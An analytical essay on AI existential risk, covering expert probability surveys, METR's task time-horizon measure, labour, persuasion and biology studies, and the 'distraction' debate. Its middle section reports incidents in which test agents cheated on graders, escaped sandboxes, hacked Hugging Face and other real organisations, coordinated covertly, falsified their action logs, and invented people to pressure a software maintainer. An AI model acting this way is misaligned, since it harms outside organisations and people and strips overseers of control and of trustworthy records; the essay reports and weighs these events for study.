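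The median is also flawed because it can jump when opinions barely change. People like round numbers, and few of them answer 7% or 8%. Across the three versions of the question in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%. If about 20 of those researchers had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. The doubling from 5% to 10% therefore sounds more dramatic than it is, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

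The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked roughly a quarter of the researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% when the question was about AI advances in general. The first figure should be no higher than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to disaster. People often judge an outcome more likely when a question names a cause, because the cause helps them imagine it.

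Wording has its largest known effect on the dates researchers forecast. In the 2023 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this gap as an effect of framing. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart. Researchers who are this inconsistent about when AI will do all human work probably can't tell a 5% chance of catastrophe from a 10% one.

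### Who replies

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, Paul Christiano considered the possibility that concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. If that were true of the 2024 survey, the share who put the risk at 10% or more would drop from 51% of respondents to about 26% of everyone invited, which is still a large minority, and the true median would be below 10%.

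AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the real bias is smaller. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Its best evidence comes from people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of passion for the subject, and their median was also 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists produced the 2023 result, but it does not show what people who never replied would have said.

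The surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

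Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. People who attend such an event mostly already worry about existential risk, but self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers also changed the question slightly and offered ranges to choose from.

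Asking researchers what worries them most gives a very different impression. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The response rate was 4%, lower than that of AI Impacts. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts finding that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk, since someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe at some point and still worry more about deepfakes this year.

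### The forecasting panel and the Nordic poll

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict the future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month and compares their answers with the public's. Unlike a single survey, the panel also answers questions about the next few years, so the institute can check whose forecasts were right.

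In late spring 2026 the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This is a much lower threshold than extinction, but it excludes a future in which people lose control and nobody dies. The answers therefore can't confirm or refute AI Impacts' 10%. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek on Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt at such forecasts that its writers know of. It says that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still worrying.

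In 2025 a forecasting institute presented some of its expert panel's answers about AI in 2030 as probabilities, although it had asked the panellists to predict what other panellists would say. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030, which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

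In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group refused to give a number because they thought too little was known. Omni's summary doesn't include a median or a response rate, so readers can't tell from it how common each opinion was.

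A survey's median usually reflects only the respondents who were willing to name a probability, so it leaves out those who refused because they think nobody can estimate the risk.

### Named estimates

Individual estimates vary even more. Several of the estimates below come from a note in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the highest and lowest come from Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

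| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | below 1% | existential catastrophe, no date |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | death of all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction, no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
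| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | existential catastrophe, no date |

Williams's number is partly a prediction about what governments and companies will do. He could think the risk was much lower if he expected them to slow down. Someone who gives a low number might be counting on regulation, so a low number is not necessarily an argument against regulating.

One person can also give different estimates for different outcomes. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. A journalist could report either figure as his p(doom).

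Retelling can also change a number. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026) correctly says in its text that Hubinger meant the next ten years, but its summary says "this decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier.

### Whether knowledge brings concern

To find out why experts disagree so widely, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where he carried out the survey.

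Field asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Although 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, but people overlook that position when they sort experts into believers and deniers.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that operators could always switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as more like an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group also tended to know less about AI safety research.

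Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly says that just 21% had heard of it.) People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Knowledge of the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

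Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew the subject, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 respondents knew the subject, so the 15% is about four people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. If so, more experts would become concerned as they learned more. But experts who are already worried may read more about the risk, while those who think it is science fiction have little reason to learn the field's terms. The safety researchers could also account for much of the link between familiarity and concern, since they know the terms from their job and many chose that job because they were already worried.

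Experts can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them didn't know that term.

In one experiment, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell about alignment and a news article that did not mention existential risk. The texts made no statistically significant difference to people's opinions. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning persuades. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for years of study.

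The AI Impacts result counts against Field's explanation more clearly. If concern came mainly from studying the arguments, researchers who had barely thought about the subject should have given much lower estimates than the rest, but their median was the same. A better test would be to follow new doctoral students for several years and record whether they read about AI safety before or after they became worried. Researchers could also offer places on a long AI safety course by lottery and compare those who got in with those who did not.

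### What happened when the two sides argued for eight weeks

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long conversation should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in 2023 and described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in AI or its risks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events.

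The participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing and making forecasts. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

The groups did not disagree much about the next few years, which is one reason current events have done so little to settle the argument. The best short-term crux they found was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

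They differed much more about the longer term. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and change the world more slowly, which would leave people time to respond. They also assumed that humanity is hard to wipe out and that an unprecedented claim needs strong evidence. The concerned participants assumed that a new and more capable kind of agent is dangerous until someone shows otherwise. People who start from such different assumptions can read the same report about an AI system and both feel that it confirms their view.

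But the groups were closer than the numbers for 2100 suggest. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe outcomes short of extinction, such as a large fall in population or in well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI was unsafe, but that the worst was far away or that people would survive it.

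The project had only 22 participants, so it can't show how experts in general would respond to such a discussion. Some participants had also worked on the question for years, and such people are probably the hardest to persuade. Still, the project is decent evidence that ignorance of the other side's arguments is not the main cause of the disagreement.

### The objection to putting a number on it

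Narayanan and Kapoor objected in September 2026 that such probabilities rest on no special knowledge. They had explained why in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the risk of extinction by AI, so the estimates are personal judgements, and stating them as percentages doesn't make them more accurate.

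A forecaster's good record on other questions helps less than one might expect. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. Even if every estimate was exactly right, this result had a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so it is weak evidence on whether the forecaster should have said 0.1% instead. Hubinger's forecast couldn't be proved wrong by everybody being alive in 2036 either, because he considers survival more likely. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes this complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

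Hinton defended Hubinger's figure in a BBC interview, but he also said there that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of human researchers. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have published. If several chatbots all answer 10%, they are probably drawing on the same few polls, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

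AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are probably unreliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys show this is false. Second, much as Price argues, governments can't avoid guessing, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments often act sensibly without agreeing on a probability. They favour measures that would help in many different futures, such as better defences against hacking and engineered diseases. This approach works well for cheap precautions, but not for a long halt to AI development, which would be justified only if the risk were fairly high. Refusing to halt also assumes that the risk is not that high. Some rough estimate is therefore unavoidable, though this gives no reason to trust any particular one.

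Richard Hanania concludes from the 2024 survey, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field is too divided to give outsiders a consensus to trust. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He is right that there is no consensus on the size of the risk. But even 1%, the low end of the middle half, equals the risk that justifies heavy spending in Jones's model, although Jones's 1% falls within about a decade and the researchers' estimates had no time limit. The survey therefore gives little support to anyone who is sure of doom or sure that there is nothing to worry about.

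### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts treats people who publish research on AI as the experts. They know how the systems work, but different steps of a scenario may require different experts. For example, judging whether an AI could kill everyone with an artificial virus requires knowing how hard such a virus is to make. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that the process would most likely fail.

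AI safety researchers know the arguments about extinction best, but people who find those arguments silly rarely make a career of studying them, so the field may overrepresent people who take them seriously. Company staff see new models months before anyone else, but their shares, colleagues and reputations may influence their judgment.

Superforecasters have the best general record, but they have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI specialists. The superforecasters also gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. The specialists also thought this unlikely, giving it 8.6%. When the institute checked the short-term predictions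 in 2025, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about extinction. The record so far therefore doesn't show which group to trust about 2100, though it is a reason to discount confident predictions that AI will progress slowly.

Emily Bender's complaint in September about how news coverage constructs expertise applies more to interviews than to surveys. A television producer who invites a worried AI engineer, and then perhaps a critic for balance, has already decided whose knowledge matters. Viewers can't tell whether the engineer's view is common. AI Impacts at least invites every author it can find from the six conferences and journals it covers, including those who think the subject is nonsense.

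But AI Impacts also decides in advance who is an expert. Bender is a linguist and Merchant a journalist, and the people whose jobs and data they write about do not usually publish at machine learning conferences. Leaving them out makes sense in a survey about whether an AI could learn to deceive its developers, but much less sense in one about which of AI's dangers should come first. Priorities depend partly on what people value, and machine learning researchers have no special authority on that.

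## What has been observed of AI progress, control failures and social effects

People who consider the risk urgent say that AI is improving very fast, that it sometimes escapes its developers' control, and that it already affects jobs, opinions and access to dangerous knowledge. Researchers have tested parts of all three claims, so experts who disagree about the year 2100 can still examine the same measurements.

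### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays experienced programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and times them. It then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

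P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes or less. A company therefore can't rely on such a model to finish a 12-hour job.

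The time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and an AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% figure also doesn't show how much success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

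| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The first five values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last comes from the later analysis of modelling assumptions. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' values by up to 20%, so the table probably overstates the horizons of the later 2025 models.

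METR calculated that the time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest. The fastest rate is the least certain because it is based on the fewest models. Using its older set of tasks, METR calculated a doubling time of 109 days from 2024.

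Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. A large error in the latest value would barely change the doubling time. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can find online, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would lengthen the doubling time only to about five months. The measure is therefore a much better guide to how fast AI is improving on these tasks than to how capable a particular model is.

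### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model would fail half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and added a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of its roughly 230 tasks would take a person at least eight hours, and METR has measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. When a model can do most of the long tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate the horizon.

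The result can then depend on the easiest tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when counting cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when discarding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considers none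 of the three estimates robust.

Critics had already found weaknesses lower on the scale. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Both are good reasons to ignore small differences between models, but neither accounts for a 200-fold increase.

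A more serious limitation is that the tasks are mostly about software. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one main author warned that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results a computer can check, whereas much real work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and someone's judgement of whether the result is good.

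### Whether research is speeding up

Recursive self-improvement requires AI to speed up AI research, and the evidence that it does so is weaker. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace, although its researchers can use new Claude models before the public. This finding deserves particular weight because a company that wanted to impress investors would have preferred the opposite. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

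OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR also didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, though it relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Both judgements concern models from before GPT-6.

AI could take on longer tasks without research speeding up. METR points out in its note on limitations that an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change.

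Even an AI that could complete, on its own, software tasks that take people several months would be some way from being able to defeat humanity, because writing software is very different from outmanoeuvring governments. The gap would look smaller if independent researchers found that AI was choosing a laboratory's experiments and had multiplied its research pace several times over, and that the gain continued through several generations of models. A high score on another set of programming tasks would be much weaker evidence.

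### What AI agents did in July 2026

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on 898 exercises, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents got around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network.

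Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

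Many of these agents were working on exercises that had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to produce the answers by cheating but expected an automated grader to also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

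Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, partly because doing so might help the group. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the others. But the group was disorganised, and agents sometimes got in each other's way or ignored requests to stop.

OpenAI's timeline puts the first such message in a training run on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. In early July, security staff rebuilt the affected system after an outage. This erased the message board, but the people in charge of the response did not understand its significance. Agents set up a new board within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

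Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the intrusion. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Singal writes that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Either way, Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

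The outside investigation confirms much of OpenAI's account, but Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, could not run the main model involved, and had to rely heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that they examined a short period. That period did not include the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

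The incident led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during six of those runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the testers had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

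The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic hopes this means newer models behave better, but says that three incidents are too few to tell.

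In August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident from its own tests in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

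| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | about 700 agents in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | agents got around the controls | left open by mistake | allowed on purpose |
| Did agents know the targets were real? | many did | sometimes | unclear |
| Outside review | completed, with a narrow scope | planned with METR | planned with METR |

Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to Veiga.

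### Loss of control or poor security

Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no AI to sell, or of the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face made public before OpenAI did. The more serious disagreement is over whether the incidents show an early loss of control or an ordinary security failure in badly isolated tests.

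Anthropic's incidents fit the second explanation best. The company told its models something false about their surroundings, asked them to attack a target and accidentally gave them a route to real targets. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The details mostly support this conclusion, though it is also a convenient one for Anthropic. The main exception is Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real.

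AISI also made mistakes that contributed to its incident. It allowed internet access, turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and never told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to think the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

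The Hugging Face incident gives the most support to the idea of an early loss of control. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but they got out. They organised themselves in a way nobody had planned and continued after recognising that they were breaking the rules. Some stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts.

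The agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found agents testing this on a small scale in about 7% of the records they examined. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, and the investigators found no agent that said it wanted to fool humans. This is reassuring about the agents' motives, but the same trick could mislead a person who relied on those records.

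Better security would probably have prevented all three incidents, but security was not necessarily the only problem. A weak barrier explains how an agent got out, but not why it tried to or why it continued after noticing that it had gone too far. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term fits agents that pursued a request in ways the person making it would not have wanted.

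The July events were still far from a takeover. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, which gave them little reason to keep running after it. Many of their runs ended around the start of 12 July, and activity on the message board then dropped. Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. OpenAI stopped the remaining runs after its alert on 19 July and later paused some of its training. In September Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, as Veiga reported. The July events make that warning easier to take seriously, but the agents lost access to one company's servers and did not show that a swarm could keep control of the whole internet.

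Researchers could learn a lot by repeating such tests in a properly sealed environment and changing one condition at a time. They could give agents solvable exercises, state clearly which systems are off limits, and count how many still try to get out. If almost none did, poor test design would look like the main cause. If many did and also resisted being stopped, the idea of an early loss of control would be much more convincing.

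It also matters whether people notice when models misbehave. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR warned, however, that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them. On 26 June, the day METR published the report, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal system, according to a timeline OpenAI released two months later. The July incident shows that people can overlook even faults that are fairly easy to see.

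### Jobs and persuasion

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records covering millions of workers to compare occupations that AI can affect strongly, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. They adjusted for changes that affected a whole company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. An update in August 2026 put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

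The 19% fall is relative to a comparison group, so it does not necessarily mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the comparison group, it would be about 89 in the exposed group.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. The data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

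Both studies could be right. The Danish data end in 2024, before companies had today's AI agents, and the survey mainly covered people who already had jobs. Companies that keep their staff but stop hiring beginners would show up much more clearly in the Stanford data. But American technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and both hurt beginners. The Stanford economists found a similar pattern after excluding technology companies, so these pressures are probably not the whole explanation.

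Neither study provides much evidence about extinction risk, because a company with fewer junior programmers is still run by people. Job losses matter to the argument mainly as a possible first step in a gradual handover of control to AI, and payroll data can't show whether such a handover is happening. A better study would track who approves important decisions in companies and governments, how often they overrule an AI, and whether they could still do the work without it.

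Persuasion is closer to the feared scenarios, because an AI that could persuade people to act for it would not need weapons or robots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the changes that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

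Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with skilled humans in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence than questionnaire answers because they cost people money. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, while most people can ignore a stranger who contacts them online.

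Giving money to a charity is also harmless. Persuading an engineer to hand over a password, or an officer to disobey orders, would be much harder. In AISI's test, the agent tried to manipulate a software maintainer, who refused. Researchers could narrow this gap by testing whether AI can persuade trained staff to break a security rule when they have been warned that the AI will try.

### Biology

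The fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon can also be tested by experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

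In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The difference, about four people against five, means very little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

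No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. It would also help to test people who already have some training, since they are more likely than beginners to get far enough for good advice to matter. If the models clearly helped participants in such a trial, the misuse scenario would be more plausible, but an attacker would still have to obtain a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and release it without being caught, and the world would have to fail to contain it.

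## Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

Employers, police forces and fraudsters already use AI in ways that hurt people, while nobody is known to have made a biological weapon with its help. Many researchers who study these present harms say that talk of extinction draws attention, money and lawmaking away from them. This distraction argument could be right even if the danger of extinction is real and the people who warn of it are sincere. It is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

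### The argument, premise by premise

The best-known version of this argument is Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published in June 2023, four weeks after the Statement on AI Risk. The journal's editors gave two main reasons for changing the subject. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete over AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also thought doomsday talk lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group on AI's social effects, told them that the industry's letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

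*Nature*'s editors wanted future summits to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this demand disapprovingly and objects that the editorial dismisses the arguments about risk without engaging with them.

Both of the editors' reasons describe damage that could happen even if nobody paid less attention to bias or surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, build a fuller argument out of the editorial and similar articles:

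1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It leads AI companies to frame that discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
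3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

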